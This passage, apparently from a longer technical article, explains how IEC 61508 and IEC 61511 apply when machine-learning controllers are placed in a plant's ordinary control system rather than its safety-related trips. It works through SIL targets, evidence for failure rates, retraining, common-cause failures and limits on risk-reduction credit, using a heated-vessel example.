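# Placing machine learning in the control system rather than the safety-related system under IEC 61508

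## Control systems and safety-related systems in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for functional safety, the part of a machine's or plant's safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable equipment working correctly when something dangerous begins to happen. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in the late 1990s. The standard has seven parts, four of them mandatory. It is generic, and committees have based sector standards on it, including IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery. Manufacturers also certify products such as safety controllers directly against it. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, says it is nicknamed "the manufacturer's standard".

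IEC 61508 distinguishes the control system, which runs a plant, from the safety-related systems, which keep it safe. Engineers who want machine learning in a plant usually put it in the control system, because software in a safety-related system needs a kind of evidence that is hard to produce for learned software. Whether this placement protects anyone depends on how the two systems connect and on what the designers of the safety-related system assumed.

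### A heated vessel and its trip

For example, an electric heater warms a liquid under pressure in a steel vessel. If the liquid gets too hot, the pressure rises until the vessel ruptures. The vessel, heater and pipework are the equipment under control (EUC), a term that covers any machinery, apparatus or plant used for manufacturing, transport, medicine or other activities.

IEC 61508 defines the equipment under control (EUC) control system as a system that "responds to input signals from the process and/or from an operator" and generates outputs that make the equipment operate in the desired manner (quoted in Ladkin 2008, *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*). For example, a temperature controller reads a thermometer in a liquid and adjusts the heater to hold 150 °C. The definition does not specify how the system determines its outputs, so a neural network fits it as well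 as a conventional control loop does.

The vessel also has a trip, with its own thermometer, a small logic unit and a switch that cuts the heater's power at 180 °C. Cutting the power is a safety function, meaning a function that achieves or maintains a safe state for the equipment with respect to a specific hazardous event, here a rupture from overheating. The thermometer, logic unit and switch together form the safety-related system. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a national edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, reproduces the formal definition: a "designated system" that carries out the required safety functions and is intended to achieve the integrity they need. Somebody decides to designate the system and documents that decision, and obligations follow from it.

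Most of the time the trip does nothing. If the controller's output sticks at full power and the liquid passes 180 °C, the trip has to act, which is called a demand.

A control system can itself be safety-related. In some equipment the control function continuously keeps the plant in a safe state, and a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless some other protection intervenes. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reposts IEC guidance, gives burner control in furnaces and fly-by-wire flight controls as examples. A learned controller in this role would have to meet all the requirements for a safety-related system. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a paper on protecting particle accelerators, notes that separate control and safety systems are preferred under the standard, but that designers may build safety functions into a control system under rules that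 protect the more critical functions from failures of the less critical ones.

Analysts first estimate the risk from the equipment and its control system together, with no protection added. They then compare it with the risk that society will tolerate, and the gap is the risk reduction that the trip and any other measures must provide. The ordinary controller's behaviour therefore affects how much risk reduction the trip must provide, even when nobody has designated that controller as safety-related. Ladkin points out that analysts do this for one hazardous event at a time and never for the total risk.

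### Random and systematic failure

The contacts of the heater switch may weld shut after some years, which engineers call a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when this will happen, but records from many similar switches give a usable failure rate. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the manufacture or the procedures, and only a change to one of these removes it. If the engineer who wrote the trip logic typed 280 instead of 180, every copy of that logic will fail every time the liquid overheats.

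Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, as Carrone observes. Carrone's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The launcher carried two inertial reference units, one as a backup, with identical hardware and software. The backup shut down because a number was too large for its 16-bit format, and the active unit failed in the same way one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight. A second unit is good protection against random failure, but it could not protect against a software fault that both units shared.

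The draft third edition of Part 1, set out in CENELEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It nevertheless allows a designer who has met all the requirements to claim that a safety function achieves its numerical target. For software, the number therefore rests on a convention about good development practice rather than on measurement.

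### Safety integrity levels and demand modes

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL applies to a function, such as cutting the heater at 180 °C, not to a device. Each level has two numerical ranges, and the one that applies depends on how often demands arrive.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Corresponding risk reduction factor (RRF) | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
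|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A higher level also brings stricter requirements on hardware architecture, programming methods, tools and procedures, and for software, the level means these requirements. According to Lundteigen, some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic, while railway signalling relies on it. Ladkin reports an objection from the software engineer Martyn Thomas that the standard gives no guidance on developing functions that fall below the lowest SIL, even though a function that must fail dangerously no more than once in ten thousand hours, for example, may be hard to build and may matter a great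 deal.

The boundary between the modes is one demand a year. Below it a function works in low-demand mode, and the basic relation is

frequency of the hazardous event = demand rate × PFD.

Lundteigen gives an example with a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. With one demand a year, the hazardous event happens 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. The risk reduction factor, 1/PFD, is 200.

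The relation overestimates the rupture rate when demands are frequent. Suppose a trip suffers hidden dangerous failures at a rate λ, and technicians test and repair it at intervals of τ. A failure stays hidden for half an interval on average, so the PFD is roughly λτ/2. With one failure per million hours and a yearly test, the PFD is about 0.0044. Multiplying by ten demands a year gives 0.044 ruptures a year. But the trip fails only 0.0088 times a year, and each hidden failure can lead to at most one rupture before somebody finds it, so the product is about five times too high. With demands this frequent, the next demand exposes the fault before the next test does, and the failure rate per hour is the better measure.

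The two measures coincide when the demand rate equals 2/τ, twice the test frequency. The same figure appears in an older definition of low-demand mode, given in IEC guidance from 2005 and reposted in Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High Demand Or Continuous Mode Of Operation?*, which requires a demand rate no greater than one a year and no greater than twice the proof-test frequency.

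### Why learned software stays out of the safety function

The standard's software methods begin with a written specification. Engineers break it down into an architecture, then modules, then code, and check each stage against the one before. Lundteigen traces one requirement, that the software shall trip a reactor on high pressure, down to a specific transmitter, a numbered input card and a numbered channel. An assessor can trace the requirement in either direction.

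In a trained network, the choice of training data takes the place of the specification, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text explains, and there are no individual statements to trace a behaviour back to. Hazards also become hard to treat separately. In conventional software, an engineer can add a measure against one hazard and test it alone, whereas adding training examples for one hazard may change how the network behaves in the others. The usual testing techniques are also less effective, because they rely on a rough match between the structure of the problem and the structure of the program, which most learned models lack.

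Lundteigen states that the 2010 edition does not permit artificial intelligence, and lists properties required in its software part that learned systems struggle to show, such as a correct specification and predictable behaviour. TR 5469 makes the milder claim that mature functional safety standards in general do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. Either way, the designer of a learned trip has no accepted route to a SIL under the 2010 edition. Programmable controllers faced a similar situation when they arrived in the 1980s. Many safety engineers wanted to keep hardwired relays because they considered software opaque, easy to alter and likely to contain faults that would go unnoticed for years. Industry did not agree on methods for software until the 1990s, and IEC 61508 was one result.

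The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies. The IEC (2010) published the software part on 30 April of that year. A committee draft of the third edition's Part 1 went out on 14 February 2025, and voting on it ended on 9 May. The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. After that date, the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still listed the part as in development, with no published version to be found. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 for publication, but this estimate may be out of date because the page also puts the 2025 committee vote in early 2026. The third edition's new scope clause addresses AI.

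The usual way around this difficulty is to put the learned software in the EUC control system and keep the safety functions conventional. TR 5469 includes this arrangement in its scope, as the use of non-AI safety functions to protect equipment under AI control. On the vessel, a neural network might set the heater's power to save energy, while the trip stays unchanged. Nobody then has to prove that the network is correct, but the owner must meet four conditions, summarised in the IEC guidance on Omron's site, before leaving the controller without a safety-related designation.

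### How a controller outside the safety function still affects safety

A learned controller on the vessel can still make a rupture more likely by creating demands on the trip, sharing parts with it, or violating an assumption behind the trip's design.

HSE, the British safety regulator, advises designers to consider how a non-safety control system fails wherever its failures can raise the demand rate on the safety-related system. Suppose the old controller overheated the liquid once in ten years. With a PFD of 0.005 for the trip, a rupture would follow once in 2,000 years. If the network runs the liquid hotter to make the process more efficient, and overshoots once a year, a rupture would follow once in 200 years. The risk is ten times higher even though the trip is just as reliable. A controller that overshot less often than the old one would lower the risk, but a new controller has no operating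 record to show how often it overshoots, and retraining may make an existing record a poor guide.

Shared parts are a bigger problem, because multiplying the demand rate by the trip's probability of failure assumes that the controller and the trip fail independently. Suppose both read the same thermometer, and once in fifty years it drifts low. The controller adds heat because the liquid seems too cool, and the trip does not act because the same false reading stays below its set point. The trip's chance of failing on this demand is close to 1 rather than 0.005, so this fault alone contributes 0.02 ruptures a year, four times the figure for the independent trip with one demand a year. E2G's *Engineering 101*, a guide from an engineering consultancy, warns of the same effect with shared logic units and shared final elements such as valves. Sharing is tempting with a learned controller, since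 extra inputs often improve its performance and the trip's thermometer is already in place.

Broken assumptions are harder to spot, because every component may work as specified. One common assumption concerns how long the safety function has to respond. The trade journal PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides the process safety time, which runs from the start of an upset to the unsafe condition, into the time to reach the trip point and the time left for the safety function to respond. Suppose a vessel becomes unsafe at 200 °C and the designer expected the liquid to warm by at most 2 °C a minute. A trip at 180 °C would then leave at least ten minutes to respond. If the network has learned to heat in bursts of 10 °C a minute, only two minutes remain, and a heater that stays hot for three minutes after losing power may carry the liquid past the limit, a failure that the PFD does not cover.

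A cautious designer would have assumed full heater power, so no controller, learned or otherwise, could heat the plant faster than the calculation allows for. But if the designer based the heating rate on how the old controller ran the plant, a new or retrained controller could exceed it. The change reviews that Lundteigen describes begin with a proposed change to the safety-related system, so a plant that relies on them alone could retrain its controller without anyone rechecking the calculation.

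## The four conditions for leaving a control system outside the safety-related system

An owner may leave a controller without a safety-related designation, even though its failures place demands on a trip, if the controller meets the conditions in clause 7.5.2.4 of IEC 61508-1. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To* reprints an IEC summary of the clause from 2005, and HSE's guidance for sites with major accident hazards fills in the detail. The conditions are:

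- The owner must have evidence for the dangerous failure rate that the risk analysis assumes for the control system.
- The assumed rate may not be lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.
- Analysts must determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes of the control system and take them into account when they specify the safety functions.
- The control system must be separate from, and independent of, all the safety-related systems.

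An owner who cannot meet one of these must designate the control system as safety-related and give it a SIL.

The clause number comes from the first edition. IEC's 2010 edition and draft third edition both still have a clause 7.5 on overall safety requirements, but the draft's foreword lists renumbered clauses among the changes. Anyone citing the sub-clause should check it in the edition that applies to their plant. The IEC summary requires a rate higher than 10⁻⁵, while HSE's wording also permits a rate of exactly 10⁻⁵, but this difference has no practical effect.

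### The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour

A year has 8,760 hours, so 10⁻⁵ per hour is about 0.088 dangerous failures a year, or one in 11 years. This limits how low a failure rate the owner may claim, but does not set a minimum performance for the controller. A controller that fails dangerously once a month can satisfy the clause if the owner declares that rate and the trip can cope with it. Conversely, the calculation must treat a controller that fails dangerously once a century as if it failed once in 11 years.

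The limit is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the upper end of the SIL 1 range in continuous mode (10⁻⁶ to just below 10⁻⁵). An owner who claims a lower rate for an ordinary controller is claiming SIL 1 performance from equipment that nobody built or assessed to SIL 1. HSE states that a continuously operating control system with such a claim behind it "provides safety functions, and is safety related".

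The heated vessel example shows what would happen without the limit. Suppose society tolerates one rupture in 10,000 years, and all demands on the trip come from the controller. The table gives the performance the trip would then need.

| Claimed failure rate of the controller | Demands per year | What the trip must achieve | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (below the limit) | 0.00088 | PFD of 0.11 | below SIL 1 |
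| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 0.088 | PFD of 0.0011 | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 0.88 | PFD of 0.00011 | SIL 3 |
| 10⁻³ per hour | 8.8 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour | SIL 3 |

In the top row, the trip could fail on one demand in nine and the figures would still be acceptable. Nearly all the protection would then come from a controller that had not been subject to any of the standard's software requirements.

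The bottom row uses the failure rate per hour because demands come more than once a year. A trip that fails dangerously once in 10,000 years is then good enough, however often the controller goes wrong. An owner with no evidence about a controller could therefore assume the worst and buy a SIL 3 trip. Few owners would choose this lightly, because every trip stops production and wears the switch.

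The claimed rate also affects maintenance. As a rule of thumb for low-demand systems, HSE recommends a proof-test interval one-tenth of the average time between demands. That means a test about every 14 months if a demand occurs every 11 years, and every six weeks if there are 0.88 demands a year.

### Evidence for the failure rate

HSE accepts operating experience of the system in a similar application, a reliability analysis, or data from industry databases as support for the rate. For a standard temperature controller, a database figure is often enough because many plants have run the same product for years. Databases can also supply figures for the industrial computer that runs a neural network and for its input and output cards. They have no figures for a network newly trained for one vessel, and the hardware figures don't cover the network's errors, because it can set the wrong power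 while the computer is working correctly.

Operating experience is the obvious substitute, and the mathematics is short. If dangerous failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, the owner needs a failure-free period long enough to bring that chance down to 0.05:

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

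For 10⁻⁵ per hour, this gives about 300,000 hours, or 34 years on one unit. For 10⁻⁴ per hour, it gives about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years. If one failure occurs during the period, the owner needs about 474,000 hours, or 54 years, to support 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and report that so many hours are hard to accumulate in practice. (Braband works for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland.) Their SIL 1 figure corresponds to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 range, so it is ten times the hours an owner needs to support a claim at the limit for an ordinary controller.

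A manufacturer could collect 300,000 hours in one year from 34 units. For a trained system, however, Braband and Schäbe require that all the copies be similar and operate in similar environments. Thirty-four vessels with the same conventional controller might qualify. If each vessel has a network trained on its own data, the manufacturer has a year of operation from each of 34 different controllers. If all the vessels have the same network, it will operate with liquids, heaters and operating habits that were not in its training data, and someone will have to argue case by case whether the vessels are similar enough.

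The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful for software. Software failures look random only because the situations that trigger them arrive at random, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many of those situations the record contains. In 3.4 years a vessel might run steadily for 30,000 hours and start up ten times. Ten start-ups without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure in as many as 26% of start-ups. A controller prone to failing when started from cold could therefore pass the 30,000-hour test.

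If an operator sees the temperature climbing, switches off the network and takes over by hand, the trip never acts and its log records no demand. An owner who counts only trips will therefore get too low a rate, and the error will be largest in the early months, when operators watch a new controller most closely.

The remaining kind of support is reliability analysis. Braband and Schäbe propose treating a trained model as a statistical model with a calculable probability of error, and giving it a share of the budget for random dangerous failures. They illustrate this with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number. If the numbers for each class are normally distributed, the means, the spreads and the threshold between the classes determine the two error probabilities. They call the example academic because it assumes that the true distributions are known, and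 nobody knows them for a real plant.

This would be hard to apply to the vessel. A network that sets the heater once a minute makes 60 decisions an hour. If every wrong decision were dangerous and the errors were independent, 10⁻⁵ per hour would allow one error in six million decisions. That limit is too strict, because one bad minute does little harm to a large body of liquid. But the errors are also not independent. Braband and Schäbe observe that when a model misclassifies one point near a boundary, it misclassifies a whole set of points around it. The temperature in the vessel changes slowly, so a network that errs at 14:00 will receive almost the same input at 14:01 and probably make the same error. It takes a long run of errors to overheat the liquid, and accuracy on a test set does not measure how long such runs last.

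Carrone similarly argues that testing conventional software for long enough to give high confidence in its reliability would be impractical. The clause is less demanding because it lets the owner choose a higher failure rate that the evidence does support. For a new learned controller, that rate will probably be 10⁻⁴ per hour or higher, and the owner will need a more reliable trip to compensate for the missing evidence.

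### Retraining and the operating record

Owners retrain learned controllers when the feedstock changes, equipment ages, or more data comes in. On a strict view, the retrained network is a new controller and its operating record restarts at zero. If the network is retrained every three months, no version accumulates more than about 2,200 hours of operation. Even with no failures, that record can't support a claim of fewer than about 12 dangerous failures a year.

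An engineer who corrects one line of conventional software can usually trace which functions depend on it and argue that the others are unchanged, so nobody discards the software's whole history after each patch. The strict view is easier to defend for retraining, which can alter every weight in a network at once, with no comparable way to show that its behaviour at start-up is the same as before. An owner can find large differences by replaying old sensor records through both versions and comparing the outputs, but those records show how the vessel responded to the old network. Once the new network chooses a different heater power, the vessel moves to temperatures that the records may not contain.

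Engineers could instead claim a failure rate for the retraining procedure rather than for one version. Twenty consecutive quarterly versions with no dangerous failure in five years would support a rate of about 0.6 a year, provided that the next version resembles the earlier ones as closely as they resembled each other. That is plausible for routine updates with the same type of network and the same kind of data, but not when the engineers change the network's design or training objective. For the vessel in the table, claims of 12 and 0.6 failures a year both lead to a SIL 3 trip, so the lower claim may not be worth arguing for.

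Freezing the network is the simplest way to keep the record valid, but the owner gives up some of the benefit of learning. Conditions in the plant may also drift away from the training data, so the current use may no longer be the "similar application" that HSE asks for, even though the software has not changed.

### Finding the dangerous failure modes

For a conventional controller, analysts can start from the ways the equipment fails. HSE lists loss of main power, loss of power to the inputs and outputs, open and short circuits, out-of-range readings, failed processors and failed communications. Each of these has a limited number of effects, such as a heater stuck on, stuck off or frozen at its last value. The same list applies to the computer that runs a neural network, but it does not cover cases where the computer is working correctly and the network receives an unfamiliar combination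 of inputs. Nobody can list all of those combinations.

HSE wrote its guidance when several parts of the first edition of IEC 61508 were still drafts, and it covered this case only briefly. It advised treating the use of an "expert or other deductive or learning system" for direct process control as novel and assessing the risks adequately, but it gave no method for the assessment.

One workable method is to ignore the causes and start from the actuators, like the cautious designer who assumes full heater power. For overheating, the analysts check that the trip can handle full power starting from the hottest normal temperature. This is consistent with Braband and Schäbe's account, in which hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box whose internal technology does not matter. The analysis also still holds after retraining, because the new network controls the same heater.

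The method becomes harder as the number of actuators grows. If ten valves, pumps and heaters can each go to minimum, go to maximum or freeze, there are 59,049 combinations, not counting the order in which they fail. When the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reviewed the non-safety control systems of power plants, it looked at failures occurring "either singly or in selected combinations". Selecting combinations is reasonable when each actuator has its own controller, since independent controllers will rarely fail together. But a single network that drives all ten can send them all to bad positions at once. Analysts who consider only one failed output at a time would miss this.

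Some combinations of outputs also defeat a trip that works correctly. Suppose the network controls a stirrer as well as the heater. If it runs the heater at full power with the stirrer stopped, the liquid around the heater may boil while the trip's thermometer, on the far side of the vessel, still reads 160 °C. This can happen without any component failing, because the trip's designer assumed that the liquid would be well mixed and the network can stop the stirrer.

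Sequences need the same attention. HSE gives the example of a control system that measures out reagents for a batch, where the wrong quantities could start an unintended reaction. The owner needs protection of sufficient integrity outside that control system, because otherwise the sequence itself is performing a safety function. The same applies to a learned controller that chooses quantities to improve the yield.

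Engineers often put software limits around a learned controller, such as a rule that the heater may never exceed 60% power. These limits are sensible, but they do not necessarily shorten the list of failure modes. If the rule runs in the control system, it can fail along with that system, and an analyst who treats 80% power as impossible is relying on ordinary software to prevent a hazard. Using a heater that is physically too small to deliver that much power avoids this reliance. HSE likewise favours inherent safety and simple technology over complex protective systems. However, a smaller heater also warms the liquid more slowly in normal operation.

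The assumption that the network can produce any output the actuators allow is pessimistic, and on some equipment it will lead the analyst to conclude that no trip could act in time. The owner would then have to change the equipment or restrict what the network can reach. But it is hard to see how else an analyst could claim to have determined all the reasonably foreseeable failure modes of a learned controller.

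### Separation and independence

If a controller causes 0.1 demands a year and the trip has a PFD of 0.001, hazardous events happen at a rate of 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴ a year, or once in 10,000 years. Suppose instead that both read the same transmitter, the device that sends the temperature reading, and that it fails 0.01 times a year in a way that makes the controller cause a demand and stops the trip from detecting it. As with the shared thermometer on the heated vessel, every such failure leads to the hazardous event, so these failures add 10⁻² events a year, a hundred times the original rate.

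A better trip will not help. If the owner spends money to reduce its PFD from 0.001 to 0.0001, the total falls from 0.0101 to 0.01001 a year, an improvement of less than 1%. In general the frequency of the hazardous event is

demand rate × PFD + rate of shared failures,

and the trip's SIL affects only the first term.

Carrone defines a common-cause failure as one or more events that make two or more separate channels fail at the same time. Two separate transmitters can still fail this way, through a design fault if they are the same model or because a technician calibrates both wrongly. If they are the same model and one failure in twenty affects both, the shared rate is 0.0005 a year, which is much better than 0.01 but still five times the contribution from independent failures. Using two different kinds of instrument reduces the shared rate further.

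The IEC summary requires separation and independence without qualification, whereas HSE asks for systems that are "sufficiently independent" and for a defined method of achieving that independence wherever they share parts, services or staff. The formula gives a way to judge what is sufficient. On this vessel, shared failures would have to stay near 10⁻⁵ a year to be a minor part of the total. No ordinary transmitter is that reliable, so the trip needs a transmitter of its own.

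If an engineer copies the trip's sensor reading to the network over a one-way link, the network cannot disturb the trip's electronics, but a false reading reaches both. Giving a learned controller its own thermometer as well may not solve this problem. The two readings nearly always agree in the training data, so the network may have come to depend on either one, and the engineer cannot tell which without feeding in false values and watching the output. It is safer to keep the trip's signal out of the network and have simple, separate software compare the two thermometers and raise an alarm when they disagree. HSE recommends this kind of comparison for finding dangerous sensor failures.

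Valves and switches need as much care, since HSE observes that actuators are frequently the least reliable part of a trip. If the controller and the trip share a fuel valve, a valve stuck open both creates the demand on the trip and prevents the trip from shutting off the fuel. HSE also warns against assuming that a control valve can shut off a flow completely. For electrical equipment, it advises that the trip signal should act directly on the final contactor, the heavy switch that carries the power, because programmable motor controls can fail in ways that are hard to predict. The trip on the heated vessel should therefore open its own contactor rather than send an "off" command to the power unit that the network drives.

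Whether a shared power supply matters depends on what the trip does. Switching off a heater needs no power, so a supply failure that stops the controller also leaves the heater off. But if a reactor's chemical reaction generates heat, the trip may have to pump in coolant, which needs power. If the normal and emergency cooling pumps share a supply, one electrical fault starts a runaway reaction and disables the emergency cooling.

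A network connection can spread faults less visibly. HSE describes how a remote diagnostic system might alter a safety function's parameters or take processor time from a time-critical function. Learned controllers tend to need more connections than conventional ones, since data has to leave the plant for training and new weights have to come back. If the workstation that loads the weights can also change the trip's set point, an error or an intruder can affect both the controller and the trip. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, but leaves the detailed precautions to other standards.

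Two systems can also depend on the same mistake. If engineers train the network in a simulator that underestimates how fast the liquid heats, and the trip's designer uses the same simulator to choose the set point, the network will tend to overheat the liquid and the trip to act too late. Physically separating the systems does not prevent this, but a test on the real vessel might reveal the mistake.

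Even when the two systems share nothing, the timing of demands can make their failures dependent. The PFD calculation assumes that demands are no more likely to arrive when the trip is unavailable. Operators sometimes override a trip during start-up, when readings are outside their usual range. If one in ten of the controller's demands comes during a start-up with the trip overridden, then 0.01 demands a year occur with no protection, which is as bad as the result with the shared transmitter. A learned controller is also likely to have the least training data for start-up.

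The same analysis should cover alarms. HSE gives one in ten as a typical probability that an operator fails to respond correctly, so an alarm can reduce demands on the trip by up to a factor of ten. An owner who counts on this reduction should not let the learned controller generate the alarm, because a controller with an incorrect temperature estimate will not raise an alarm about it.

Two other parts of the standard deal with independence. The allocation clause in Part 1 applies when an owner divides the required risk reduction among several systems. Before multiplying the systems' contributions, designers have to consider common-cause failures and show that simultaneous failures are unlikely enough for the target. Under Part 2, designers must treat equipment that performs both safety functions and ordinary functions as entirely safety-related, unless they can show that a failure of the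 ordinary functions cannot cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. This second rule applies when a network and a trip share one processor.

### When the controller must have a SIL

The level that a designated controller needs depends on how much the owner relies on it. If the owner wants to claim a dangerous failure rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour, the controller must meet SIL 1. Failing the independence condition can require a much higher level. If society tolerates 10⁻⁴ ruptures a year on a vessel, and a failure of the shared transmitter leads straight to a rupture, the transmitter may fail dangerously no more than about 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is a SIL 3 requirement. The designation also covers supporting equipment, because HSE counts every element that a safety function needs, including its power and other utilities, as part of the safety-related system.

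Some definitions of a safety-related control system can obscure the fact that the owner has a choice. *Safety-Related Control System*, a glossary entry from the engineering equipment users' association EEMUA, applies the term to any system that actively controls the equipment and could enter an unsafe state if it departs from its design intent. Read literally, this includes almost every heater controller, even one backed by a SIL 3 trip. HSE's definition is narrower and depends on whether the system provides a significant risk reduction or has to work for the equipment to stay safe.

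Designating a conventional controller as safety-related adds work and expense, but a learned controller may be unable to comply with the 2010 edition at all. Braband and Schäbe report that a table in Part 3 marks artificial intelligence for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. They argue that the entry covers systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault, not controllers designed to learn. That is a fair reading, and the entry would leave SIL 1 open in any case. But the controller would still have to meet the general software requirements, including a correct specification and predictable behaviour, and Braband and Schäbe can offer only statistical predictability instead of the usual kind.

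The draft third edition of IEC 61508 would open a route for some kinds of AI software, partly through additional requirements in a separate technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Until an edition with such a route applies, an owner whose learned controller misses one of the conditions will usually have to correct the shortcoming, for instance by fitting a second transmitter, or by claiming a higher failure rate for the controller and buying a better trip.

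## How much risk reduction a process control system may be credited with

IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, calls the ordinary control system the basic process control system (BPCS) and the safety-related system a safety instrumented system (SIS). The four conditions above treat the control system as a source of accidents, but IEC 61511 lets an owner claim that the control system also prevents some accidents. The owner can claim a risk reduction of at most a factor of ten for each protective function, which can determine whether the trip has to meet SIL 2 or SIL 3.

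### Two roles for one control system

In a petrol tank filled from a pipeline, for example, a gauge measures the level, the BPCS displays it in the control room, and an operator or the software closes the inlet valve when the tank is full. If the gauge sticks at half full, petrol keeps flowing in until the tank overflows. The BPCS failure is then the initiating event, which starts the sequence leading to the accident.

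The same BPCS may run another function that interrupts the sequence, which engineers call a protection layer. For example, a second level sensor could sound an alarm through the control computer, prompting an operator to close a different valve. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which regulators, companies and trade unions wrote after the Buncefield explosion, requires a layer to be effective, auditable, and independent of the initiating event and the other layers. An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do, and acts in time. The second sensor and its alarm are therefore only part of a layer, which also includes the operator's response and the valve.

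HSE treats the operators who normally control the level as part of the BPCS. If an operator forgets to stop a transfer, the owner may not be able to rely on the same person to respond to a later alarm. If the gauge fails, the owner cannot claim credit for an alarm that uses that gauge, but may be able to claim it for an alarm that uses an independent sensor.

### The limits in IEC 61511

Clause 9.3 of IEC 61511-1 sets four limits for a BPCS that does not itself conform to the standard:

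- The owner may claim a risk reduction factor (RRF) of at most 10 for a BPCS protection layer, which is a PFD of 0.1.
- If the BPCS starts the event, the owner may claim only one such layer.
- If something else starts the event, the owner may claim two, for a combined factor of 100.
- Each layer must be separate and independent enough, from the initiating source and from the other layer, to deliver the claimed reduction.

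Ed Marszal, who has contributed to the American committee on the standard since 1994, gives an example of this count on a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis. In a fired heater, liquid flows through tubes in a firebox, and the tubes can melt if the flow stops. The BPCS controls the flow, raises an alarm when the tubes get too hot, and turns the burner down to a minimum when the flow is low. If a pump fails, the owner may claim credit for both the alarm and the burner turndown. If the flow controller fails, the owner may claim credit for only one of them, probably the alarm, because the burner turndown usually uses the same flow sensor as the failed controller.

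Marszal's rule of thumb is that two functions in one BPCS may share only the central processor, and need separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves. Marszal reports that fault tree analysis, which traces how combinations of component failures lead to an accident, supports a total risk reduction factor of 100 for this arrangement, but not 1,000.

As a simplified example, suppose two layers share a processor that fails on 0.2% of demands, and each layer's own parts fail on 8%. Both layers fail together with a probability of about 0.002 + 0.08² = 0.0084, which gives a risk reduction factor (RRF) of 119. A third layer of the same kind would reduce this probability to about 0.002 + 0.08³ = 0.0025, an RRF of only 400. Even with perfect sensors and valves, the RRF could not exceed 500, because the processor would still fail on one demand in 500.

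A backup processor does not remove this restriction. Many control systems have a "hot standby" that takes over when the primary processor fails. According to a note in the standard, the two are not independent, since they share components such as the backplane and the transfer mechanism. The standby also takes over only if the system detects the failure. If both processors run the same neural network and it outputs a bad valve position, no hardware has failed, so nothing triggers the standby.

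### Why a larger claim needs a safety instrumented system

Marszal traces the factor of ten to procedures from the early 1990s, and HSE's 2009 guidance already cites it from the first edition of IEC 61511. The limit on the number of layers came with the second edition in 2016. IEC TR 61511-4 (2020), a technical report on the changes between the editions, explains that the committee had adapted the first edition's requirements on systematic errors mainly to independent safety functions, but plants were increasingly running several such functions on shared automation systems. Without a limit, an owner could claim a factor of ten for each of four functions in one computer, for a total risk reduction factor of 10,000.

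The technical report also describes common misreadings of the first edition. The second edition put more weight on managing how equipment performs over the years and less on a calculation at the design stage.

In Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* (2018), the safety consultant Angela Summers says the total is 100 because engineers do not design a BPCS in accordance with IEC 61511. HSE gives a more concrete reason for limiting claims about ordinary control systems. Small changes to their hardware and software may not go through the change control and re-evaluation that the standard requires for a SIS. A function might therefore achieve a PFD of 0.01 when tested but no longer achieve it after an undocumented edit.

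An owner who wants to claim a risk reduction factor of more than ten for a BPCS layer must design and manage the BPCS to IEC 61511, which in practice means building a SIS. For conventional software, the obstacle is cost. For a learned function, there is no accepted way to show compliance with the software requirements of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, so ten is probably the most an owner could claim for now.

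Owners also have a practical reason to claim as little risk reduction from the BPCS as possible. The 61508 Association (2023) lists less analysis and flexibility to change and maintain the BPCS among the benefits of keeping the SIS separate. An owner who relies on a protective function inside the BPCS gives up some of that flexibility, which matters more if engineers plan to retrain a controller in the BPCS every few months.

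### A layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is the usual way of working out what the trip has to achieve. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed it in the 1990s with companies including Dow. Analysts take the frequency of the initiating event and multiply it by the PFD of each layer:

frequency of the accident = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

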